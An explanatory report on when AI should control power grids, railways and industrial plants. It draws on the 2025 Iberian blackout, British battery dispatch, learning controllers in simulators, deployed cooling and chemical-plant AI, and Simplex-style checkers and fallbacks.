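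On the morning of 28 April 2025, power on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32:00, the voltage rose at many points on the grid while large wind and solar plants were cutting their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules at the time required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less of it when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage.

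ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the expert panel's presentation of its final report, gives the times of the collapse:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
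| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are disconnected |

Each group of generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected the next group. The grid separated from the rest of Europe only 24 seconds after the first loss of generation. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

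At 12:32, operators had about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage too low, and they could only reconnect each one manually. The voltage had been rising for less than a minute when the first generators disconnected, and the panel found that the operators could not connect the remaining capacity in time.

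However, the panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US electricity research institute, notes that high voltage had already caused some large customers' equipment to disconnect around that time. That morning, operators manually switched equipment more than a hundred times in ways that affected voltage, including one reactor six times in three hours. But they did not move the grid into a more cautious state, for example by starting hydroelectric plants that could help control voltage.

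The operators did ask slower plants for help. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the fastest available thermal plant needed about 90 minutes to warm up and began only minutes before the collapse. Portugal's grid company agreed to reduce power flows, but not before 12:45. The thermal plant would have had to start warming up by about 11:03 to be ready when the first generators disconnected. That was 33 minutes after the first significant voltage variations, which is plenty of time for a person to decide.

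Nobody knew at 10:30 that they had until 12:32 to act. According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Such a display might have shown them how little margin they had while slow remedies could still help.

How far the operators were at fault is disputed. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish energy companies with power plants on the grid, paid for EPRI's review. The panel found that some conventional generators had not provided the required voltage support. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, as saying it "did not fail". The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

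### Automatic control without AI

The blackout is strong evidence against relying on manual switching when voltage can get out of control within a minute, but much weaker evidence for using AI, because the proposed remedies are mostly conventional. They include having generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage, correcting their protection settings and keeping the grid within a narrower voltage range. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official summary, calls the solutions "already technologically deployable".

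Accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors. Power Magazine presents it as a direct recommendation to grid companies, whereas Enlit reports that the panel wanted the matter analysed in detail and a common European approach considered where appropriate. The technology is well established. EPRI reports that France's grid company uses it on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. These schemes use local controllers that respond to high or low voltage and need no training.

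Renewable plants can do something similar. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) invited them to apply for a voltage control service due to start on 1 January. To qualify, a plant must show it can follow a voltage target in real time.

Faster switching might not have been enough. Red Eléctrica's blackout report (2025) argued that shunt reactors are static and cannot make up for generators that fail to adjust continuously, as the rules require some of them to do. But the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In either case, the grid needed equipment that could absorb more reactive power, and making decisions faster is of little use without that equipment.

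Speed alone is a reason to give an AI authority only when a person has too little time to review the action and no simple rule can choose it well enough. For high voltage, a simple rule is usually enough, since a controller can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. The Czech overload required a search through many possible actions, but it lasted eight minutes. A tool as fast as the agent that Fuxjäger and colleagues built could have left the operators most of that time for review, if it had good data and a remedy existed.

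Emergencies that meet both requirements probably exist. For example, several lines might overload at once, leaving a minute to choose among thousands of possible switching combinations to relieve them. This category is narrower than "events faster than people", and neither of the 2025 blackouts clearly belongs to it.

Acting quickly can also create risks. EPRI notes that a burst of switching can outpace contingency analysis and leave the grid in a state that nobody has studied. Within ten minutes on the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. An AI controller could make changes much faster. It would have to check the grid's new state after each one, because the regular analysis would not keep up.

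### Approving a response in advance

People can also meet a short deadline by deciding what to do before the emergency starts. Pre-armed protection schemes, such as the remedial action schemes on many grids, work this way. Engineers study a possible failure and choose a trigger and a response, and operators then arm the scheme. A common version reduces a generator's output, or disconnects the generator, when a line overloads. EPRI notes that more elaborate schemes use synchronised measurements from across a wide area to control power plants and batteries.

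With pre-arming, people study a possible emergency and decide how to respond in advance, without time pressure, so only detection and execution are left for the emergency. An armed scheme acts when the operator does nothing, but a person has already approved that particular response, as with batch approval of a fixed list.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to anticipate the emergency. In Spain and Portugal, automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were built mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. The cascade on 28 April came from high voltage. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further, so the schemes may have made the problem worse.

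Schemes for high voltage are also hard to write. Disconnecting generators can raise the voltage too, as happened in the Iberian cascade. EPRI's remaining options include switching nearby reactors, setting well-placed batteries to charge, and deliberately blacking out part of the grid to save the rest. EPRI considers this last option very risky.

Combinations of failures cause similar problems. Before the Czech incident, operators had a plan for losing the 400-kilovolt line, including a reconfiguration to relieve an overloaded transformer. The plan did not cover losing generation at the same time. In its final findings, published in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the panel attributes the growing overloads to this loss of generation. Automatic load shedding also failed to save the isolated area. Frequency there fell at up to 3.5 hertz per second, fast enough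 to drop from 50 to 49 hertz in under 0.3 seconds.

Other automatic responses had helped to cause the overload. The Czech energy regulator's final report, *Pracovní skupina k vyhodnocení výpadku elektřiny ze dne 04.07.2025* (ERÚ, 2026), describes how the loss of the line disturbed voltage and frequency nearby. Protection settings triggered the disconnection of solar plants. Several other plants switched to a mode meant for running an isolated area, and some of them then reduced their output or shut down. In all, the area lost about 470 megawatts. An independent review by the Czech Technical University recommended that the (N-1) check cover the transition after a failure as well as the state in which the grid settles. A grid that passes a check of only the settled state can still fail during the transition.

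Prepared responses also go out of date. Load-shedding schemes around the world have increasingly disconnected less demand than expected, which EPRI attributes partly to changing patterns of consumption and the growth of small generators. In Spain, some generators had protection settings below the required voltage limits and disconnected too early. Even if an engineer had good reasons to approve a setting years ago, that approval provides little assurance unless someone checks that the setting still suits the grid.

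An AI controller could in principle respond to combinations of failures that nobody had listed. But it learns from simulations, which can leave out the same dangers that engineers miss when they write protection schemes. Before a blackout in Brazil in 2023, the grid company didn't see the danger because the models of solar and wind equipment were inaccurate. When one 500-kilovolt line disconnected, the resulting cascade of failures cut off power to about 30 million people. A controller trained on those models would probably have treated the grid as safe too.

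## When there are too many decisions for people to approve

Human approval can fail even when no single decision is urgent. Operators may receive more proposals than they can read. Approving actions in batches, or letting the AI act alone, reduces the number of decisions that reach a person. A different problem arises when there are so many possible actions that nobody can tell whether the proposed one is a good choice. An AI can deal with this by searching through the options, and a person can still approve what it finds.

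### How many decisions one person can handle

A standard formula gives the workload of a control room:

workload = decisions per hour × hours per decision ÷ number of operators.

Suppose an AI sends 60 proposals an hour, each takes two minutes to review, and three operators share the work. The workload is 60 × (1/30) ÷ 3, or 0.67, so each operator spends two thirds of the time on reviews. If a storm doubles the number of proposals, the workload rises to 1.33. The operators can then review only 90 of the 120 proposals that arrive each hour, and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. (All the figures in this example and the next two are invented.)

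Delays become long well before the workload reaches 1, because proposals arrive unevenly. In the textbook case of one operator, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is

review time × workload ÷ (1 − workload).

If each review takes two minutes, 15 proposals an hour keep the operator busy half the time, and the average wait is two minutes. At 27 an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 18 minutes. If an overloaded power line left only five minutes for review, it would probably disconnect while the proposed remedy was still in the queue, unless the operator dealt with urgent proposals first. Operators can shorten the queue by reviewing faster, but they can barely check a proposal in ten seconds.

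Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, approach the question from the other side and estimate how many robots one person can run at once. They call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. The 1 counts the robot the person is attending to while the others run by themselves.

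The same formula can apply to AI controllers that each run one region of a grid. If each controller works for three minutes before it needs an approval that takes one minute, an operator can manage 3 ÷ 1 + 1, or four regions. If the controllers are allowed to act without approval and work for 57 minutes before they need new instructions, which take three minutes to give, the operator can manage 57 ÷ 3 + 1, or 20 regions.

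This is an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. They also note that slowing a robot down lets its operator neglect it for longer, though it then gets less done. Similarly, a grid controller would score well if it rarely needed attention because it did very little. The formula also works best when robots need help at different times, but a storm could make every region need help at once.

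Carrying out a decision can take longer than making it. Operators of Google's data-centre cooling, for example, found it too laborious to implement an AI's recommendations by hand. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a similar difficulty on the German railway, which is piloting the assistant in six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The assistant shows its recommendations in a separate window. A dispatcher reads one, looks up the trains in the main control system, judges whether the recommendation is sensible and then telephones the local signaller. Because of this procedure, some recommendations go unused, especially when there are many conflicts between trains and the dispatcher is under stress, which is when the dispatcher most needs help.

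The railway plans to build the assistant into the control system. The dispatcher will accept or reject each recommendation on the screen, and the signaller will then do the same, so they will need to talk only if they disagree. Both will still have to approve each change, but each approval will take less time.

### Great Britain's skipped batteries

The National Energy System Operator (NESO, or ESO until 2024) balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. Owners of power stations and batteries post prices for raising or lowering their output, and the control room tries to meet its needs at the lowest cost. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction sent when the control room could have used a cheaper alternative. Some skips are unavoidable, for example when the cheaper unit is behind a congested line.

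Batteries were at a disadvantage because they are small. ESO's *Enhancing Energy Storage in the Balancing Mechanism* (2023), a presentation to the industry, put the rate of manual dispatch at two or three instructions a minute. An engineer who needed 300 megawatts might get it from one gas plant with one instruction. Getting it from ten-megawatt batteries would take 30 instructions, or 10 to 15 minutes. (The plant sizes are illustrative.)

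The presentation gave slow dispatch as one reason for skips, but there were others. ESO could not calculate more than 15 minutes ahead how much a battery could deliver, so its longer-term plans left batteries out. Software worked out the cheapest plan every five minutes, and if conditions changed in between, engineers had to find the next best option by hand.

The way engineers divided the work also caused skips. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* says the control room sorts generators and batteries into zones partly to manage workload. One engineer sets a target for each zone, and others dispatch most of the zones. An engineer who picks the cheapest unit in one zone may skip a cheaper one in another.

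LCP Delta, a consultancy that ESO hired to study the problem, calculated an average skip rate of 93 per cent for battery offers in 2023.

In December 2023, ESO launched the Open Balancing Platform. Its first function was bulk dispatch, which lets an engineer send hundreds of instructions to batteries and other small units "at the press of a single button", as ESO put it. The software works out which instructions will meet the target for the zone. According to ESO's *GCDF* (2023), a presentation to a forum on the rules of the British grid, the system could send up to 300 instructions in one run, at five per second, which takes one minute. One engineer would have needed 100 to 150 minutes to do this by hand.

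NESO reported that daily instructions to batteries rose by 940 per cent in the first year, and battery use by 290 per cent. The skip rate changed much less, because faster dispatch had removed only one of the causes of skipping. For battery offers, LCP Delta calculated a skip rate of 83 per cent in the first seven months of 2024, ten percentage points below the 2023 average.

*Skip rates* (2024), by the market analysis company Modo Energy, allows a rough comparison of bulk and manual dispatch. The overall battery skip rate fell from 90 per cent in December 2023 to 76 per cent in August 2024. Engineers still manually dispatched actions that dealt with network problems, and the skip rate for these fell only from 97 to 91 per cent. This suggests that bulk dispatch helped, although network constraints make those actions harder for batteries to perform in any case.

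The average skip rate for batteries has since fallen further, to 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). NESO has changed its method to exclude more of the unavoidable skips, so part of the fall since 2024 may be due to the new method. It credits the improvement during 2025 to several changes, including software that monitors skips in nearly real time and shows engineers which units to use next.

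Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) compares the summers of 2025 and 2026. Batteries offered more than twice as much power in the second summer, but NESO took almost exactly the same amount, so the share of offers it accepted fell by about half. This could happen without any extra skips if NESO needed no more power than before, but it shows that sending instructions quickly doesn't guarantee that batteries will be used more.

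Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* puts the total number of actions at more than 200,000 in June 2026, or about 4.6 a minute. If each action needed one instruction and they came at a steady rate, about two engineers could send them all by hand. Bursts are harder to handle, because the control room needs hundreds of actions within minutes. Even at the average rate, carefully reviewing each action for two minutes would occupy more than nine engineers around the clock. In 2023, ESO's two control rooms had 26 people for all their tasks.

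### What one press of the button decides

Bulk dispatch is a form of batch approval, so by the do-nothing test it is human-in-the-loop control. But an engineer who spends 30 seconds on a list of 300 instructions has a tenth of a second for each. In practice, the engineer decides how much power the zone should supply and when, and the software selects the batteries.

This division makes sense when the individual choices matter little. If the software skips a battery in favor of a similar but more expensive one, the mistake costs some money, and NESO estimates that all such skips together cost £2.9 million a month. The engineer still sets the target for the zone, which could disturb the frequency of the whole grid if it were wrong.

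The batch can still cause harm even if each instruction is safe on its own. If many of the chosen batteries are behind the same congested line, they could overload it together. An engineer is unlikely to spot this by reading the list, so the software has to check the whole batch against limits. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a plan, due to start in April 2026, for engineers to define the limits of a congested area while an optimiser works out the cheapest dispatch within them. Engineers would then influence dispatch more through the limits they set than through the lists they approve. If the software could also send its instructions without an engineer pressing the button, the engineers would be supervising it rather than approving each batch.

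Bulk dispatch has not obviously reduced the need for people. NESO has added a full-time engineer for battery dispatch, with cover day and night. The transition is also unfinished. NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) still lists manual instructions among the platform's functions, and NESO expects to keep some of the older systems until December 2027.

The large increase in instructions came from optimisation and faster communication, and did not require a learning controller. NESO is developing machine learning for dispatch in a separate programme. In *Volta programme*, Ahmadi describes this work as a way to compare scenarios and to support or automate operators' decisions. The programme's roadmap runs to 2027.

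### How the options multiply

Batteries are fairly easy to dispatch in bulk because their contributions add up. Ten megawatts from one battery and ten from another make twenty, unless a congested line limits how much they can deliver. Reconfiguring a grid or rerouting trains is harder because each choice changes the effect of the others.

Each further connection at a substation doubles the number of ways to arrange it, so *n* connections have 2^(*n*−1) distinct arrangements. Across a grid, these numbers multiply. If 14 substations had four connections each, every substation would have eight arrangements and the whole grid 8^14, or about 4.4 trillion. (The example is simplified, and many of these arrangements would be useless or unsafe.)

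A controller usually makes one small change at a time, so its list of actions is much shorter. Zetto and colleagues gave theirs 203 actions on the real 14-substation test grid. But a good remedy may take several steps, and there are about 8.4 million (203³) ways to choose three actions in a row. Testing them all at a thousand simulations a second would take more than two hours.

Engineers can shorten the list of actions beforehand, at some risk. Zetto and colleagues used a filter based on the (N-1) criterion to cut 203 actions to 82, but the controller learned faster and more steadily with all 203. The researchers suggest that the filter had removed unusual arrangements that the controller needed when congestion was extreme.

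The number of options in rail traffic control grows in a similar way. When two trains need the same stretch of track, a dispatcher must decide which goes first. Ten such conflicts have 2^10, or 1,024, possible outcomes, and 20 have more than a million. Trains can also take other routes or travel at other speeds. In an example from Zieger and Richta, one train has ten possible speed profiles between two signals. A decision about one conflict can also create another further along the line. *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the German railway's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, explains that the time needed to find the best timetable after a disruption typically grows exponentially with the number of trains.

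A large number of options is a good reason to let an AI search them, but a weaker reason to let it act without approval. An operator can simulate one proposed remedy to check that it keeps the lines within their limits, without looking at the millions of alternatives. The simulation won't show whether a better remedy exists, so the operator has to trust the search for that. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats this as a separate challenge from performance, because operators must be able to audit what a controller recommends.

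The German dispatching assistant partly solves the problem with mathematical optimisation. The solver calculates a bound on how good any solution could be and compares its own solution with that bound. The assistant makes recommendations only if the solution is provably within 10 per cent of the best possible one. This guarantee applies to the model of the traffic, which may be wrong, but a learned controller usually can't give dispatchers a similar guarantee.

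### What learning controllers achieve

Most research on learning controllers for power grids uses the Grid2Op simulator and a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Early winners combined learning with hand-written rules. For example, they did nothing until a line became heavily loaded, then simulated several promising actions before choosing one. Programs without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places.

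The best controller that Zetto and colleagues tested in 2026 survived 98.43 per cent of the time on the smallest of these grids by searching ahead, while a strong rival that reacts only to the current state survived 91.80 per cent of the time. The searching controller was also more consistent across scenarios, but it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for its rival. Both scores average the best result from each of four training runs, so they show what a controller can achieve more than what to expect from a single run.

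It is less clear how much of this success comes from learning. In one experiment, Zetto and colleagues removed the learned guidance that normally directs the search. Without it, the controller's average peak was 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 for the original, and the controller needed less training. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and that much of the "intelligence" may lie in the search and in rules based on physics.

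For railways, the usual simulator is Flatland, where trains move across a map of square cells and sometimes break down. Its 2020 competition was won by a planning method without learning that gave trains collision-free paths one after another. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) compared a new controller with that method and three others on 50 random cases at each of five levels, from 7 to 80 trains.

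Castagna and colleagues' controller has two parts. One decides when each train may enter the network, and the other decides at each switch whether the train should follow its planned route, take another or stop. They separated them because a train departs only once but makes many routing decisions, so a single controller would have few departures to learn from. They trained both parts to imitate the successful runs of a search program.

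With 7 or 10 trains, the older planning method got the most trains to their destinations. In dense traffic, the new controller nearly doubled the number of arrivals, but only about half of the 80 trains arrived. At most 5 per cent got stuck in a deadlock, where trains block each other permanently, but many others never set off because the controller held them back until it was too late.

The test was deliberately harsh. All trains ran at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the network at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when speeds varied. The uniform speed also favoured the new controller, because the older planning method and one of the learning methods came from tests with varied speeds and did worse here than in those tests.

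The German railway has tested learning controllers on a more realistic simulation of the network around Magdeburg. In 2024, a system combining learning and optimisation beat conventional optimisation in six of seven scenarios with 20 to 35 trains, and took 10 to 20 seconds. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) reports a newer system that steers each train separately. It succeeded in every test at a single busy station and in 94 per cent of cases on the wider network, with up to 41 trains and some unexpected disruptions. It always took less than 30 seconds, while conventional methods needed more than an hour for 35 trains.

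That comparison depends on what the conventional method has to do. The assistant now in use on German lines can work within 60 seconds per calculation because it covers a limited area, often looks only 20 minutes ahead and accepts near-optimal solutions. It also handles urban, long-distance and freight trains together. So the choice is often between a fast answer from a learned model and an approximate one from an optimiser, both available within a minute.

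### Complexity limits the AI too

The growing number of options that overwhelms operators also makes it harder for AI controllers to learn. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning often does worse than conventional optimisation on railways and scales poorly in dense networks. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a similar problem on power grids. A controller that simulates each candidate action before choosing must run many power-flow calculations, which takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates or frequent decisions. The paper's method selects a small set of promising actions for each state of the grid, but the controller can never choose a remedy outside that set.

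Another approach divides the network among several controllers. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each power line its own low-level controller and adds a higher-level one to coordinate them. In Flatland, each train has its own controller, which observes only part of the network and predicts where other trains will go. Those predictions can be wrong because the other trains' controllers are making decisions too.

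Dividing the work this way reintroduces the weakness of Britain's dispatch zones, where the cheapest choice in one zone may not be the cheapest for the country. The German assistant has the same problem where its areas meet. Neighbouring areas exchange their latest plans, but Zieger and Richta note that the plans may take several rounds to settle and that the combined result is not necessarily the best overall.

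Some operators have reasons other than scale to avoid learned controllers. The German infrastructure company must treat competing train operators fairly. Zieger and Richta consider learning methods unsuitable for this because the solutions these methods produce are hard to explain and hard to prove optimal. The assistant therefore uses machine learning only to suggest speed profiles that give the solver a good starting point.

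Operators usually consider one remedy at a time and often don't find the best solution, so an AI can be useful without finding it either. But the tests on grids and railways compare learning controllers only with other programs or with doing nothing, never with experienced operators facing the same scenarios. The tests are also far smaller than real networks. The largest Magdeburg scenario had 41 trains, while the German network carries more than 40,000 train journeys a day.

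## How AI controllers run real plants, and what limits their actions

Learning controllers for power grids and railways have mostly run in simulators, but some AI controllers have operated real equipment for years. The best-documented ones cool data centres and buildings, or regulate parts of chemical and gas plants. They act without waiting for approval, under the supervision of operators. Much of their safety comes from conventional engineering around the AI, which can block its commands or take over from it.

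### One cycle of Google's cooling controller

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre removes with chillers, cooling towers, pumps and fans. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. The operators, who had to carry out its recommendations by hand, asked whether they could have similar savings without that work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed, which controls the cooling directly. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

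1. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and energy use.
3. The program discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, and any whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
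4. The data centre's local control system receives the chosen settings and checks them against its own list of limits.
5. If the settings pass, the local system puts them into effect.

The on-site check matters because the first check runs in the same cloud system as the AI. A software fault there could both produce a bad command and let it through.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them, the confidence estimate and the double check, apply before a command takes effect. Afterwards, continuous monitoring checks for breaches of the limits, and any breach automatically switches the cooling to a neutral state. The changeover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. The cloud and the site stay in constant communication, and conventional control rules are ready as a backup. Operators can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

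When direct control began, Google measured a 12 per cent improvement in the energy needed per unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 per cent. Google credits the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added data from that of anything else that changed over the same months. One operator did see the AI find a new way to save energy, by using cold winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced energy use elsewhere in the system.

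The savings could have been larger, but Google put safety and reliability first and restricted the AI to a narrower range of operating conditions than it might have used. If the most efficient setting lies outside that range, the AI has to use the best one inside it. Gamble and Gao don't quantify the lost savings. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### From data centres to ordinary buildings

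Google and DeepMind then tested a similar controller at two sites with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains how the controller works in much more detail.

The controller chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Every five minutes it generates up to about 100,000 combinations, and ten neural networks predict the effects of each. If the ten disagree, the prediction is uncertain, so the controller leaves a margin. For an upper limit, it discards a combination when

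predicted value + uncertainty > limit,

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45 °F. A prediction of 44.5 °F with an uncertainty of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 44.8. The same prediction with an uncertainty of 0.8 fails, because the sum is 45.3. (The temperatures are invented.)

The controller then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. But 5 per cent of the time it tries a promising combination whose predicted energy use is less certain. Without an accurate simulator, the controller can learn only from the real plant, so the limits have to work while it experiments on equipment that people depend on.

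Each test lasted three months. The AI controller and Trane's conventional controller alternated daily, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand. Energy use was about 9 per cent lower under AI control at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. This is better evidence than a comparison with past performance, though it covers only two sites.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which an AI directly set the flow of air into data centres in one region. Meta trained the AI in a simulator because it considered learning on the live system too risky. Meta reports that fans used 20 per cent less energy on average and that water use fell by 4 per cent, while temperatures stayed within the required range. In 2024, the company was extending the method to its other existing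 data centres.

Such percentages are hard to compare because Google measured energy per unit of cooling, Meta measured fan energy, and each used a different baseline. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what an operator could achieve at another site. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's best-known figure, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendation system, also drew criticism for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

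It is not entirely clear what kind of AI Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, but Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The type of AI makes little difference to supervision, since the system had the same authority to act either way.

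### A distillation column in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia

The chemical company ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional automation had never done this well.

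The automation company Yokogawa built a simulator of the process and trained a reinforcement learning controller on it. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that engineers then examined the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI got direct control of the valves only after this human-in-the-loop period.

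The first test of direct control ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. According to the companies, nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. Operators working at their usual pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

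After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control, counting the steam that operators had used to hold the liquid level. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same AI model could stay in use after changes to the plant, but later reported that a new, more stable version had started in April 2022. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that a single model can cope with a modified plant.

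According to ENEOS, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the AI was "never the only safety barrier". The controller works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and safety systems remain active. Operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

Yokogawa has since moved from one column to a larger unit. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The company again trained the agents on a simulator and checked their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's control system, with its existing safety functions, and extended their control in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results in which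 the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

*LC-Opt* (2025), which provides simulated tests for data-centre cooling, suggests a similar path with an additional stage, in which the controller runs in "shadow mode" before it gets any authority. The controller reads live data and records what it would have done, and engineers compare this with what the existing system did. This is safer than the approval period at ENEOS but less informative, because the controller's actions never take effect and engineers can't see how the real plant would have responded.

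### A capable controller, a checker and a simple fallback

The Google, ENEOS and Fadhili systems broadly share a design. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify makes the decisions, separate safeguards can stop it, and simpler controls can take over. Engineers call the strict version the Simplex architecture and the wider family run-time assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

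The main advantage is that engineers don't have to prove the AI is safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the checker needs only the state of the system and the proposed command. A more complex AI doesn't make the checker harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the checker again when the AI changes. The controller in the Trane tests, for example, retrained every day. Nobody could have certified each new version, but a checker and a fallback could have stayed the same.

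Even thorough testing of the AI cannot replace limits on its actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that tests and proofs always leave a gap, because a working system will meet conditions that nobody anticipated. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with these limits, engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself.

The checker has to keep the system in states from which the fallback can still keep it within its limits. These safe states are only some of the permitted ones, so checking that the system is within its limits now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

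The overheating power line from the earlier example shows the difference. The wire has a limit of 80 °C. At 135 per cent load it heats towards 121 °C with a time constant of 15 minutes, and the fallback, a prepared switching action, takes two minutes to work. The highest temperature at which the fallback can still succeed is

121 − (121 − 80) × e^(2/15) ≈ 74 °C.

Between 74 and 80 °C, the wire is still within its limit, but the fallback can no longer keep it there. The checker therefore has to enforce a maximum of 74 °C. A slower fallback would require a lower maximum, which would restrict the AI more.

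### What happens when the checker rejects an action

Suppose the wire has reached 73 °C, and the AI proposes to wait another minute while it looks for a cheaper remedy.

1. The checker calculates that the wire would be at about 76 °C after that minute.
2. It compares this with 74 °C and rejects the proposal, even though 76 °C is within the wire's limit.
3. The fallback starts the prepared switching instead.
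4. The wire reaches about 79 °C before the switching takes effect, and then cools.
5. The system tells the supervisor what it has done.

This works only if the prepared switching still suits the rest of the grid, which the checker would also have to test.

Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if the AI regains control as soon as the danger has passed. The AI may then immediately make the same proposal again, so that control flips back and forth, which can wear out equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until a further condition is met, such as operator approval.

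In the Trane tests, conventional control rules took over automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any permitted action. Staff could also disconnect the AI when they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip a switch to reconnect it.

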